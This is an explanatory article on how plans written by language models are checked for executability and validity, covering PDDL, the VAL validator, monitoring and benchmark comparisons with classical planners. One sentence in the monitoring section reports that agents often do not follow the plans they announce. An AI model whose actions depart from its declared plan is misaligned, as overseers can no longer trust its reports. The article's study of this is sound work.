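# Checking that AI-generated plans and instructions can be carried out

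## What makes a plan executable and how it can be checked

A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, meant to reach a goal. Recipes, repair instructions, laboratory protocols and robot command sequences are all plans. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now write all of these. Automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding plans, has exact terms for what it means for a plan to work and programs that test whether it does. These terms and tests apply to any plan, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

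About 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice, according to a survey that Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, cite as a reason for studying such advice. One of their own examples concerns the owner of a share in an apartment who wants to sell it to an outsider. A language model proposed, in substance, these steps:

1. Have a notary draft a notice of the sale to all co-owners.
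2. Post the notice with a list of contents and keep the receipt.
3. Have the notary prepare the final sale agreement.
4. Sign the agreement in front of the notary, which transfers the share.
5. Collect the registered document.

Every step in the list reads well, but the list fails at step 4 because the seller would reach it too soon. The procedure the seller has to follow gives co-owners 30 days to say whether they want the share themselves, and the list doesn't include this wait.

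### States, actions and the formal definition

A state describes the facts that matter to the task at one moment, such as who owns the share, which notices have gone out, and how many days have passed. An action turns one state into another. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and its effects are the facts that it makes true or false. One precondition of signing the transfer is that the 30 days have ended, and the effect is that the share has a new owner. The goal is a condition that the final state must meet.

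Planning researchers write all this down in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Fox and Long illustrate it in *PDDL2.1* with vehicles that drive between cities. To drive from one city to another, a vehicle must be in the first city, there must be a road it can use from the first city to the second, and its fuel gauge must be above its lowest level. Afterwards the vehicle is in the second city and the gauge is one level lower. Rules of this kind make up the domain model. A separate problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In the example, a truck starts in Rome with half a tank, which is one level above empty, and has to get to Paris.

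The plan "drive from Rome to Berlin, then from Berlin to Paris" can't be carried out, even though both roads exist, because the first drive leaves the truck in Berlin with an empty tank. The truck can drive straight from Rome to Paris instead.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the general definition. Let $\gamma(s,a)$ stand for the state that results from carrying out action $a$ in state $s$. The function has a value only where the preconditions of $a$ hold in $s$, and there $a$ is *applicable*. A plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that starts in the initial state $s_0$ runs through the states

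$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

The plan is *executable* if every action $a_t$ is applicable in $s_{t-1}$, the state left by the previous action. It is *valid* if it is executable and the last state, $s_T$, satisfies the goal. If a plan has branches, the same conditions must hold along every branch that can occur.

Under this strict definition, one inapplicable action makes a plan invalid, even if whoever carries it out would have noticed and found a way round it. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as a database or a booking system. An agent's request to a tool can be well formed and still be impossible to carry out, for instance because it uses an out-of-date identifier for a record. On 200 multi-step tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.4 and following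 an unchecked plan reached the right end state 94% of the time, but every request was executable in only 47% of its runs. The agent must therefore have recovered in at least about 89% of the runs that included an impossible request. When another language model checked the plan beforehand, the share of fully executable runs rose to 94%. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed step does, which is almost none for a rejected database query but may be a great deal for a payment.

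### Five properties that people run together

Someone who calls a plan "right" may mean that it is plausible, well formed, executable, valid, or what the person wanted.

A plan is plausible if a reader goes through it and finds nothing wrong. The apartment sale passes that test with most readers.

A plan is well formed if each step is in the vocabulary of whoever has to carry it out. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had language models write plans for VirtualHome, a simulated household that supports 42 basic actions. The simulator can't interpret "open TV", which a person would understand, so the step has to be written as "switch on TV". Instructions for people have no fixed vocabulary, so the closest equivalent to a malformed step is one too vague to follow, such as a slow-cooker step that gives no cooking time.

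"Grab the milk from the fridge" is well formed in VirtualHome. With the fridge door shut it is not executable.

A plan can be executable and still not valid. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow. For turning all-purpose flour into cake flour, the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave a plan to measure a cup of flour, sift it, sift it several more times, and store it in an airtight container. Anyone can carry out these steps, but they only produce sifted all-purpose flour, because the plan never replaces two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch.

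The last property is that the goal, as written, matches what the person wants. Another request in the same collection was to blur the background in the Zoom phone app, and the model's plan replaced the background with a picture instead. If a programmer had written the goal as "the room is not visible", the plan would be valid, but the person would still not have the blur.

Every valid plan is executable by definition, but in most other cases a plan can have one of these properties without another. In the VirtualHome experiment of 2022, human raters judged 78% of the plans by the largest GPT-3 model correct, against 70% of plans written by people, yet only 8% of the model's plans were executable. Much of that gap came from vocabulary, because steps the simulator could not parse counted as failures, so the result is weaker evidence about preconditions than it seems. A plan can also be valid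 without being plausible to anyone. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) replaced every name in 360 planning tasks with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still produced valid plans for 231 of the tasks, though a human reader could have made little sense of any of them.

Separating the properties also shows where to look for faults. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues classified the failures of four older models on solvable tasks. Depending on the prompting method, 46–64% of the plans contained an inapplicable action, while 2.5–9% were executable but did not reach the goal. Only about 1% were malformed, so checking form alone would have caught very few of these models' failures.

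### Why fluent text is weak evidence

Fluency is weak evidence that a language model's plan is valid, because bad plans mostly read as well as good ones. Chang and colleagues followed five models through training and found that the form of their procedures (the right number of steps, no duplicates, little repetition) settled early. The share of procedures without a critical failure, one that would keep the user from reaching the goal, kept rising long after. Once form has settled, it no longer helps distinguish better plans from worse ones.

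Missing steps are also hard to notice when reading a plan. Whether a plan is executable depends, by definition, on the states between its actions, but the text usually lists only the actions, so readers have to work out the states themselves.

People find it hard to judge whether a plan can be carried out. Early on, many of Chang and colleagues' annotators overlooked plain failures "masked by coherent surface form", while others marked any departure from the reference procedure as an error. Agreement improved only after the researchers reworked the training material and screened for the best annotators. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an assistant that planned everyday tasks such as payments and flight bookings. Taking part in the planning and execution did not bring their trust into line with the results, and the researchers suspect that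 plausible but wrong plans misled them.

Readers can often tell whether a simple plan is correct, though. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 people short plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, and participants judged about three in four of its plans correctly. However, the robot's world was a toy one, and participants had a practice session first.

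Newer models also write much better procedures than older ones. An automated judge passed 92.1% of the plans written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the most recent model that Rahmani and colleagues tested. The model had more difficulty finding a fault in a given procedure. When the researchers replaced one step with a step from a related procedure, it identified the substituted step 66.5% of the time. Across the 12 models in the study, those that wrote better plans also tended to be better at finding the substituted step, but even the most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, missed it in almost three cases out of ten.

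### Validation, simulation and execution monitoring

Validation tests a plan against written rules before anyone carries it out. A validator needs the domain model, the initial state, the goal, and the plan in a notation it can parse. It works through the plan from the initial state and reports whether every action is applicable and whether the goal holds at the end. VAL, the standard validator, can also identify the first step that fails and the precondition that was not met. Validation misses anything the rules leave out and any change in the world since the initial state was recorded.

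Simulation also comes before the real run, but it uses an imitation of the world instead of rules, such as a physics engine for a robot, a copy of a database or a virtual kitchen. It needs a working imitation and a starting state close to the real one. It can reveal a failed precondition that nobody thought of. For example, a simulated robot arm hits a shelf because both have shapes, even if no rule mentions shelves. In practice, simulation and validation overlap. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a system that simulates a language model's plan on a graph representing the world, then reports inapplicable steps, unmet goal conditions and breaches of safety rules. A simulation misses whatever the imitation lacks. VirtualHome lacked some of the actions and objects that household tasks require, which is one reason raters found only 70% of the human-written plans in it complete. A single run also covers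 only the starting conditions chosen for it.

An execution monitor compares the real state with what the rest of the plan needs while the plan runs, so that the agent or a person can stop or replan when they differ. It needs readings of the real state, from sensors or tool output, and a record of what the later steps depend on. Monitoring can catch a part that breaks halfway through or an agent that has departed from its own plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that, under a generic set-up on three benchmarks, only 22–45% of runs kept the structure of the plan that the model had announced. Checking the announced plan therefore reveals little about the other runs. But a monitor may detect a problem only after a step that nobody can undo, and it misses any fact that no reading covers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38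 studies and rates runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but notes that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches.

### A verdict relative to the rules

When a validator accepts a plan, it means the plan will reach the goal if the world starts in the state described in the problem file and behaves as described in the domain model. Fox and Long note that any model of a physical system simplifies. The check can therefore accept a plan that fails when someone carries it out (a *false pass*) or reject one that would have worked (a *false alarm*).

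If a checker's model of a kitchen leaves out fridge doors, the checker can approve plans that can't be carried out. For example, "Walk to the fridge, grab the milk" satisfies every rule in the model but fails in a real kitchen when the fridge door is shut.

Omissions can also produce false alarms. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a delivery problem that a language model had translated into PDDL. The package, truck, starting point and destination were correct, but one road between two locations was missing, so no drive was applicable and the problem had no solution. The truck in Rome has a similar problem in a manuscript copy of the PDDL2.1 paper, where the predicate connecting Rome to Paris is misspelled "acessible". A program that reads the file literally will either reject it, because the domain model has no predicate of that name,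 or treat the road as missing. In the second case, the truck can't drive directly and runs out of fuel on the detour through Berlin, so a seemingly easy goal has no valid plan.

Such slips matter more when a language model writes the rules as well as the plan. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8–34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning.

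### How errors add up

Suppose that a plan has 20 steps, that each works 98% of the time, that failures are independent, and that a single failure ruins the plan. The chance that all 20 succeed is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

A third of such plans fail, even though each step seems almost certain to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing every step falls to $s$ after $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. It falls to 50% after about 34 steps when $p$ is 98%, and after about 69 when $p$ is 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes from this arithmetic that once steps are reliable, a small further gain in reliability makes much longer tasks feasible.

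Real failures are seldom independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because an agent may recover from an error and errors may depend on one another, which can push the true figure well above or below it. It cites an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its accuracy on later steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and argues that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong. On the favourable side, Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. If steps were independent, a 50% chance of success at that length would require 99.96% success per step. The models did particularly well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats, so that one correct step makes the next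 more likely to be correct. The 67% is therefore only a first guess, reasonable when nothing else is known about the plan.

A check has error rates of its own, and their consequences depend on how many of the plans were good to begin with. Suppose that 40% are good, and that the check catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 plans:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
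|---|---|---|
| 400 good plans | 380 | 20 (false alarms) |
| 600 bad plans | 60 (false passes) | 540 |

Of the 440 accepted plans, 60 are bad, or about 14%. A user who hears that the check "catches 90% of bad plans" may well expect at most 10% of accepted plans to be bad. A second, independent check with the same error rates would bring the share below 2%. But two validators that use the same domain model are not independent. If the model omits a fridge door, for example, both will miss errors that involve the door.

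If 92% of the plans are good, the same check lets through far fewer bad ones, and they make up less than 1% of accepted plans. The main problem is now false alarms, since 46 of the 118 rejected plans (39%) would have worked. People who see that many false alarms have a reason to start overriding the check.

The rates in these examples are round numbers, but Rahmani and colleagues measured real ones by comparing automated judges with the majority view of three people on 200 generated procedures. GPT-5 rejected 87.1% of the bad procedures and accepted 83.8% of the good ones. A smaller, cheaper judge trained to imitate it rejected 80.2% of the bad procedures and accepted 84.8% of the good ones. If 40% of the plans in a batch were good, about 19% of the plans GPT-5 accepted would be bad, compared with about 26% for the smaller judge.

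Even measured error rates may not hold for a different set of plans. On the 200 procedures that people had labelled, the cheaper judge passed 84.8% of the good ones. At that rate, it would pass no more than 84.8% of any model's plans, even if all of them were good, yet it passed 92.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its error rates on those plans must therefore have differed, and anyone who relies on such a judge has to measure its error rates again on the plans it will be used on.

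## VAL, the program that checks plans against written rules

VAL, the standard validator for plans in PDDL, was first used to check plans in the International Planning Competition, which gives planning programs from different research groups the same problems and compares their results. Five programs took part in the first competition, in 1998. Drew McDermott, the chief organiser, wrote a small checker for PDDL that accepted only plans in which one step follows another.

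The 2002 competition was harder to judge. Its organisers, Derek Long and Maria Fox, had added durations and numerical quantities to PDDL. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2011) reports that fourteen planners entered. Fox and Long put the number of plans at about 5,000, too many to check by hand.

Entrants could also disagree about what a correct plan was. When actions can overlap, for example, it can be unclear whether one action may use a fact at the moment another changes it. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) point out in *VAL* that no answer was widely accepted. Even a planner that had been proved correct was correct only under its developers' reading of the language. Fox and Long had published a formal definition, but few people read such definitions in detail. VAL let entrants check doubtful plans against the definition, and they used it to debug their planners before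 the competition.

One entrant, IxTeT, produced nine plans that VAL accepted and ten that it could not check because IxTeT's notation differed from PDDL's. Those ten plans may still have been valid.

VAL outlasted the event it was built for. The International Planning Competition's *Demo problems* page for 2014 still names it as the plan validator.

### A PDDL action, line by line

Blocksworld is a standard practice problem in planning. A robot hand moves blocks, one at a time, between a table and the tops of other blocks. The rule below covers taking one block off another. Programs that read PDDL ignore whatever follows a semicolon on a line, so each line can include a plain-language explanation.

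```
(:action unstack                ; The action "unstack"
  :parameters (?x ?y - block)   ; involves two blocks, x and y.
  :precondition (and            ; It is possible only if
    (on ?x ?y)                  ;   x sits directly on y,
    (clear ?x)                  ;   nothing sits on x,
    (handempty))                ;   and the hand is empty.
  :effect (and                  ; Afterwards
    (holding ?x)                ;   the hand holds x,
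    (clear ?y)                  ;   nothing sits on y,
    (not (on ?x ?y))            ;   x is no longer on y,
    (not (clear ?x))            ;   x is no longer free to pick up,
    (not (handempty))))         ;   and the hand is no longer empty.
```

The names with question marks are blanks. A plan fills them in, so that `(unstack c a)` means "take block C off block A".

Blocksworld has three more actions. `pick-up` takes a clear block from the table into an empty hand, and `put-down` returns it to the table. `stack` places the held block on another block, which must be clear. Afterwards the upper block is clear, the lower one no longer is, and the hand is empty.

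Two conventions keep the rules short. Any fact not listed in the problem file starts out false, and an action changes only the facts named in its effects. Under the first convention, leaving a single road out of the file can make a delivery problem unsolvable, because VAL treats that road as nonexistent.

### How VAL checks a plan

VAL takes a domain model, a problem file and one or more plans. For a plan without durations, it works like this:

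1. It parses the files, that is, it breaks the text down into actions, objects and conditions. It can't check text that breaks PDDL's grammar.
2. It checks types. If the problem file doesn't list the table as a block, `(unstack c table)` fails here, before VAL has computed a single state.
3. It takes the first action, fills in the blanks in the matching rule, and tests the precondition in the current state. If the precondition holds, VAL deletes the facts that the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and moves on to the next action.
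4. If a precondition does not hold, VAL stops and reports that the plan has failed. A more detailed report names the action and the facts that were wrong.
5. If it gets through every action, it tests whether the goal holds in the last state.

Suppose that A and B are on the table, C is on A, and the goal is to have A on B. Someone proposes a four-step plan: take C off A, put C on B, pick up A, and put A on B.

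| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | `(unstack c a)` | A and B on the table; A and B clear; hand holds C |
| 2 | `(stack c b)` | C on B; A and B on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |
| 3 | `(pick-up a)` | C on B; B on the table; C clear; hand holds A |
| 4 | `(stack a b)` | none, because B is not clear |

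VAL reports that `(stack a b)` has an unmet precondition at step 4 because `(clear b)` is not true. The mistake is in step 2, which puts C on B, the one block that has to stay clear. Replacing step 2 with `(put-down c)` makes the plan valid. VAL's message identifies the step that fails, but the plan's author still has to work back to the cause.

A checker that tested only the goal would pass the faulty plan. If it applied the effects of step 4 without checking whether the step was allowed, A and C would both sit directly on B, and "A on B" would count as achieved.

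VAL's repair advice is based only on the logic of the precondition. The download page for *VAL* gives the example of a rule that Bob can review a book only if he has it and it is open, unless the book isn't worth reading. Bob has a book worth reading, but it is closed. VAL's advice is either to make it true that the book is open or to make it false that the book is worth reading. Either change would satisfy the rule, but Bob can make only the first.

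### Durations, numbers, continuous change and outside events

PDDL2.1 can describe tasks that take time and overlap. An action with a duration has conditions that must hold at its start, at its end or throughout. An elevator, for instance, must keep its door closed while it moves. VAL treats such an action as two instantaneous ones, a start and an end, and tests the lasting condition after each change in between. As long as facts change only at those moments, a finite number of tests is enough, and VAL can still check the plan step by step.

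When two actions overlap, they can interfere even if each is possible alone, because one may change a fact at the same instant the other needs it. Fox and Long reject any plan that relies on such exact timing, arguing that nobody carrying out a plan can achieve it. They also require every action to finish within the plan. For example, a plan that includes striking a match for its flame must also include the match burning out, because that could disrupt a later step.

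Some preconditions are numerical comparisons, such as "at least 20 litres of fuel". A plan that needs an action at exactly $\sqrt{2}$ seconds has to give a rounded time such as 1.41, so VAL accepts small deviations, up to a tolerance of 0.01 by default. It also treats two actions closer together than this tolerance as simultaneous, which can cause false alarms. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) notes that VAL rejects some valid plans if the user sets the tolerance too high.

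Continuous change is harder, because a condition can fail between two moments at which it holds. Howey and Long (2003), in *Validating plans with continuous effects*, work through the case of a generator whose fuel tank holds 60 units. The generator must run for 100 time units and burns one unit of fuel per time unit. Two spare tanks hold 25 units each, and the fuel runs out of them quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose that someone starts emptying the first spare tank into the generator after five time units. If $t$ is the time since refuelling began, the generator then holds

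$$V(t) = 55 + t - 0.04t^2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 25.$$

The generator holds 55 units of fuel at both the start and the end of refuelling, so a check at those two moments finds nothing wrong. In between, the level passes the limit of 60 at $t \approx 6.9$, peaks at 61.25 and falls back below 60 at $t \approx 18.1$, so fuel spills for more than 11 time units. To catch this, a validator has to find when the level crosses the limit.

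Refuelling can safely begin no earlier than 6.25 time units after the generator starts. A cruder model, which adds all 25 units of fuel at once, would rule out refuelling before 25 time units had passed. No plan that causes an overflow would pass the check in this example, but many plans that work would be wrongly rejected.

Finding every crossing can be very difficult for more complicated curves. VAL handles polynomials and some exponential functions. Users can also set it to assume that a condition holds when the mathematics is too difficult for it to check. A plan that passes this way is valid only if somebody confirms the assumption.

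Some changes happen without being actions in the plan. For example, a bath overflows when the water reaches the rim. PDDL+, a further extension of the language, describes such changes as events, which happen as soon as their conditions become true. A validator therefore has to check for possible events as well as the actions the plan lists. In *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) calculate that one rule with four blanks, each of which 25 objects could fill, stands for $25^4 = 390{,}625$ possible events. To reduce the work, VAL tests only the events that a recent change could have triggered.

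Events can also follow one another without end. In a simple model of a bouncing ball, each bounce is shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. VAL either fails unpredictably on such a model or never stops. When to test the goal is also a matter of judgement, because an event may undo the goal after the last action. VAL tests it after the last event, but Howey and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue a plan succeeds if the goal lasts long enough to be useful.

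### Planning for a Mars lander

The same researchers tried VAL on planning for Beagle 2, a small British-built Mars lander with a jointed arm that carried scientific instruments. The lander was lost on arrival in December 2003, so the plans never ran on Mars. The project used the lander's design to study how people and software could build plans together, and its domain model grew to nearly 70 actions.

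*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) describes a person's proposed plan for examining a rock called "peanuts" by moving the arm near it, taking a close-up photograph, and then taking a long series of microscope images.

VAL finds that the microscope has not been focused or moved to the rock. Only one action in the model can focus it, so the software adds that action, along with an arm movement. The next check shows that the arm movement comes too late, so the software adds an earlier one. This one conflicts with the photograph, because the arm must stay still while it is taken. The software then proposes taking the photograph 99 seconds earlier and delaying the arm movement and everything after it by 66 seconds, and that version passes.

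The software could have run all these rounds by itself, but Howey and colleagues made it stop after each one so that the person could accept, change or reject the repairs. This matters because a repair that satisfies the rules may still be a poor choice for reasons the rules leave out.

They then checked the same finished plan again, changing only the starting state so that the battery was almost flat. This time the plan failed. Early in the morning the instruments drew more power than the solar panels supplied, and the charge fell below its permitted minimum. Doing everything later in the day would have fixed the problem, but the software couldn't yet work that out.

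This fault was found because the domain model included the physics of the battery. MAPGEN, NASA's planning tool for its Mars rovers, kept its power model in a separate program. Howey and colleagues consider this arrangement highly accurate, but it gives the planning software no access to the reasons for a power failure, which makes repairs harder to find.

### Who checks the checker?

Entrants in the competition used VAL to debug their planners, so a mistake in VAL could spread to the planners. VAL's download page lists "significant bug fixes" in 2010 and offers no warranty.

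One remedy is a second validator. Patrik Haslum wrote INVAL, the Independent PDDL plan Validator, as a simple, slow program that closely follows the published definition of the language. According to its documentation, users can have more confidence in a verdict when both programs agree. When they disagree, one of them has a flaw or the definition of PDDL is ambiguous. But INVAL doesn't handle plans with durations, which account for most of VAL's complexity.

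A stronger remedy is to prove that the validator is correct. In 2018, Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, did this with Isabelle/HOL, a program in which people write mathematical proofs and a small core checks every inference. They also compared their validator with VAL and INVAL and found faults in both:

- VAL could accept a wrong plan. In one example, an action needs the fact `(P OA OB)`, and VAL took the different fact `(P O AOB)` to satisfy it. The names in both facts run together as "OAOB", which may be how VAL confused them.
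- VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action without preconditions.
- VAL crashed on 111 problems from past competitions.
- INVAL never finished on some models whose types referred to one another in a circle.

Of these faults, only the crashes had shown up on the competition problems, so years of routine use had been a weak test of VAL's verdicts. The wrong acceptance is the most worrying fault because nothing alerts the user to it.

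For a problem $P$ and a plan $\pi$, the theorem that Abdulaziz and Lammich proved amounts to

$$\text{the checker accepts } (P, \pi) \iff P \text{ is well formed and } \pi \text{ is valid for } P.$$

The double arrow means that the checker never accepts a plan that is invalid under the rules in $P$ and, for a well-formed problem, never rejects a valid one. Abdulaziz and Lammich defined "valid" in Isabelle in about 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code for the same job in VAL, so a person can realistically read their definition and judge whether it is right. They also proved that the definition agrees with an older mathematical account of planning.

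The proof does not cover the parser, which turns the text files into the objects that the theorem is about, or the part of the program that displays the result. If the parser misread a file, the checker would correctly check the misread version, and its result might not hold for the original file.

The 2018 validator also left out durations, which Abdulaziz and Koller added four years later. On the plans they generated for the 2014 competition problems, their validator always agreed with VAL and never took more than a second. It calculates with exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance and avoids the false alarms that a badly chosen tolerance can cause. Its parser has still not been proved correct.

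The largest gap is that a proof of this kind can't show that the domain model matches the real world, because the theorem takes $P$, which contains the model, as given. If the model omits a fridge door, a proved validator will give the same false pass as any other, and the proof will still be correct. To find the omission, someone has to compare the rules with the real kitchen.

### Checking a plan and finding one

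Checking a plan takes little computation because the plan already specifies every action. If a plan has $n$ actions and each has at most $k$ conditions, a validator tests at most $nk$ conditions, plus the goal. A planner with $b$ possible actions at every step has $b^n$ sequences of length $n$ to choose from. With ten possible actions and 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ sequences, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years to go through them all.

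Real planners search far more efficiently than this, but the gap remains. In 2002, the most successful fully automatic planner, LPG, solved 372 of the 428 problems it attempted, and MIPS solved 331 of 508. On Settlers, a set of 20 problems about mining and building, the automatic planners together solved only six. TLPlan solved all 894 problems it tried, but people had done part of the work of finding plans by writing search advice for it in each domain.

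Checking times are short. In Abdulaziz and Lammich's tests on competition problems, VAL took at most 0.63 seconds on any plan it could handle. Their own validator took at most five seconds, and INVAL took at most 51.

This advantage has limits. Checking takes more work as the plan gets longer, and a problem with a short description can have a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, takes at least 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs, and a validator has to go through every one. Howey and colleagues also note that fixing a faulty plan is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch.

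Rejecting one plan or many also doesn't show that a problem has no solution. That requires a separate proof. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends the Isabelle approach to such proofs for problems whose actions have durations.

When a trustworthy domain model exists, even an unreliable planner can be useful, because checking a plan takes little computation. The planner can keep generating plans until the validator accepts one. A language model can fill this role, since it writes plans quickly, though with no guarantee that they are valid.

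## Language-model plans tested with a validator

How often a language model's plans pass a validator depends mainly on the model. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote valid plans for about a third of a set of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans for three quarters of a set of problems with up to 477 blocks. The older results are still useful because they show in detail how plans fail and because the main methods for repairing them date from the same years.

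### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

The GPT-4 figure comes from PlanBench, a collection of planning tests that a program can mark, whereas earlier tests of language models' planning often relied on people's opinions of the plans. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) generates random problems in PDDL and uses templates to turn them into English. The language model receives the rules, one solved example and a new problem, and writes a plan. A parser translates the plan back into PDDL, and VAL checks whether it is valid. Seven further kinds of test cover related skills, such as predicting the state after a series of actions or replanning after an unexpected change.

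In one problem, a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 proposed moving yellow to the table, then red to the table, then orange onto red. The validator VAL accepted the plan even though moving the red block was unnecessary, because a valid plan doesn't have to be the shortest.

GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems (34%), and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 41. For comparison, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan (*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2023).

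A second version of Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words. "Unstack" becomes "feast", "pick up" becomes "attack", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Instead of putting one block on another, the model has to make one object "crave" another. Planning programs work only from the rules, so the new words make no difference to them. Drew McDermott had changed the words in the same way in the 1998 competition to make sure that the programs relied only on the rules. With a solved example in the prompt, GPT-4's score fell to 26 out of 600. Without one, it fell from 210 to 1.

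Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning from the rules. Its drop in performance on the version with strange words is strong evidence that the wording mattered. However, the human participants attempted only the ordinary version, so the comparison doesn't show how much the strange words would have hindered people.

The researchers also checked GPT-4's plans under more lenient rules. One check ignored preconditions, so any action could happen at any time. Another ignored the deletion of facts, so a block that was once clear stayed clear, and a third ignored both.

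The faulty plan in the previous section, which puts C on B and then tries to put A on B, would pass all three. If deletions are ignored, for example, B still counts as clear after C is put on it, so the last step is applicable.

If a check ignores both what each action requires and what it makes false, the order of the steps no longer matters. A plan passes if, for every goal fact that isn't already true, it contains an action that makes it true. About 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans failed even this check. These plans left out a step that the goal required, so reordering their steps could not have fixed them. For example, a plan meant to put the orange block on the red one might never include that action.

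An invalid plan can still be a useful starting point. LPG, the most successful automatic planner in the 2002 competition, repairs a flawed plan until it is valid. It averaged 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's Blocksworld plans and 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. On the renamed version of Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans gave it no advantage.

The step at which VAL stops is also a poor measure of how much of a plan is wrong. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) discusses an eight-step plan that fails at step 1 because it takes A off C when the block on C is B. Swapping A and B throughout and deleting two steps makes the plan valid. Across the language models and domains tested, only the first 2.65 actions of a plan were executable on average, while correct plans averaged 8.4 actions. A repair procedure raised the share of valid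 plans from 21.9% to 27.5%. Part of that procedure compares the faulty plan with a known correct one, so the gain is better evidence of how close the plans were to being correct than of the procedure's ability to solve new problems.

### Newer models against planning programs

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems need at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems, some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains and gave every language model one attempt at each, without tools. They checked all the language models' plans with VAL. For comparison, they ran three planners with a limit of 30 minutes per problem: LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 planning competition.

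| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners, and it solved only 14 fewer when the names were random. Models from later in 2026 probably do better.

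Gemini's written reasoning shows that, even with every name replaced, it recognised four domains from their structure, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Memories of similar problems may have helped it in those domains. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after the names were replaced, so neither familiar words nor recognition of the domain can explain most of its success.

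The results differ widely between domains, which the totals don't show. In Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems and the best planner solved 31. In Rovers, where several planetary rovers have to collect samples and send back data, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Someone who has both a language model and a planner can run both and keep whichever plan VAL accepts.

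The planners need far less computing power. They use a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a plan was valid. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and planners are still clearly better at it than language models.

Extra conditions make problems harder for language models too. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints to existing planning problems, limiting what may happen on the way to the goal. In one problem, an agent in a set of rooms has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions. The added constraints require that the green door stay locked and that, at some point after the agent has been in the first room, a purple box be in the third. The shortest plan then takes 14 actions.

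Three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, failed on this problem in different ways. In the plan from OpenAI's o3, the agent tried to pick up the box when it wasn't facing it. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plan, the agent tried to put the box down while facing a door, where there was no room for it. DeepSeek-R1's plan got the agent to the ball but broke the constraint about the box, so a check that tested only the goal would have passed it.

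All the models, including GPT-5, did worse as the number of constraints rose. The benchmark requires the shortest plan, which makes it stricter than a test of validity. But it is more lenient about actions that don't exist. If a model writes one, the program substitutes the most similar action that does exist, so it can pass a plan that differs from the one the model wrote.

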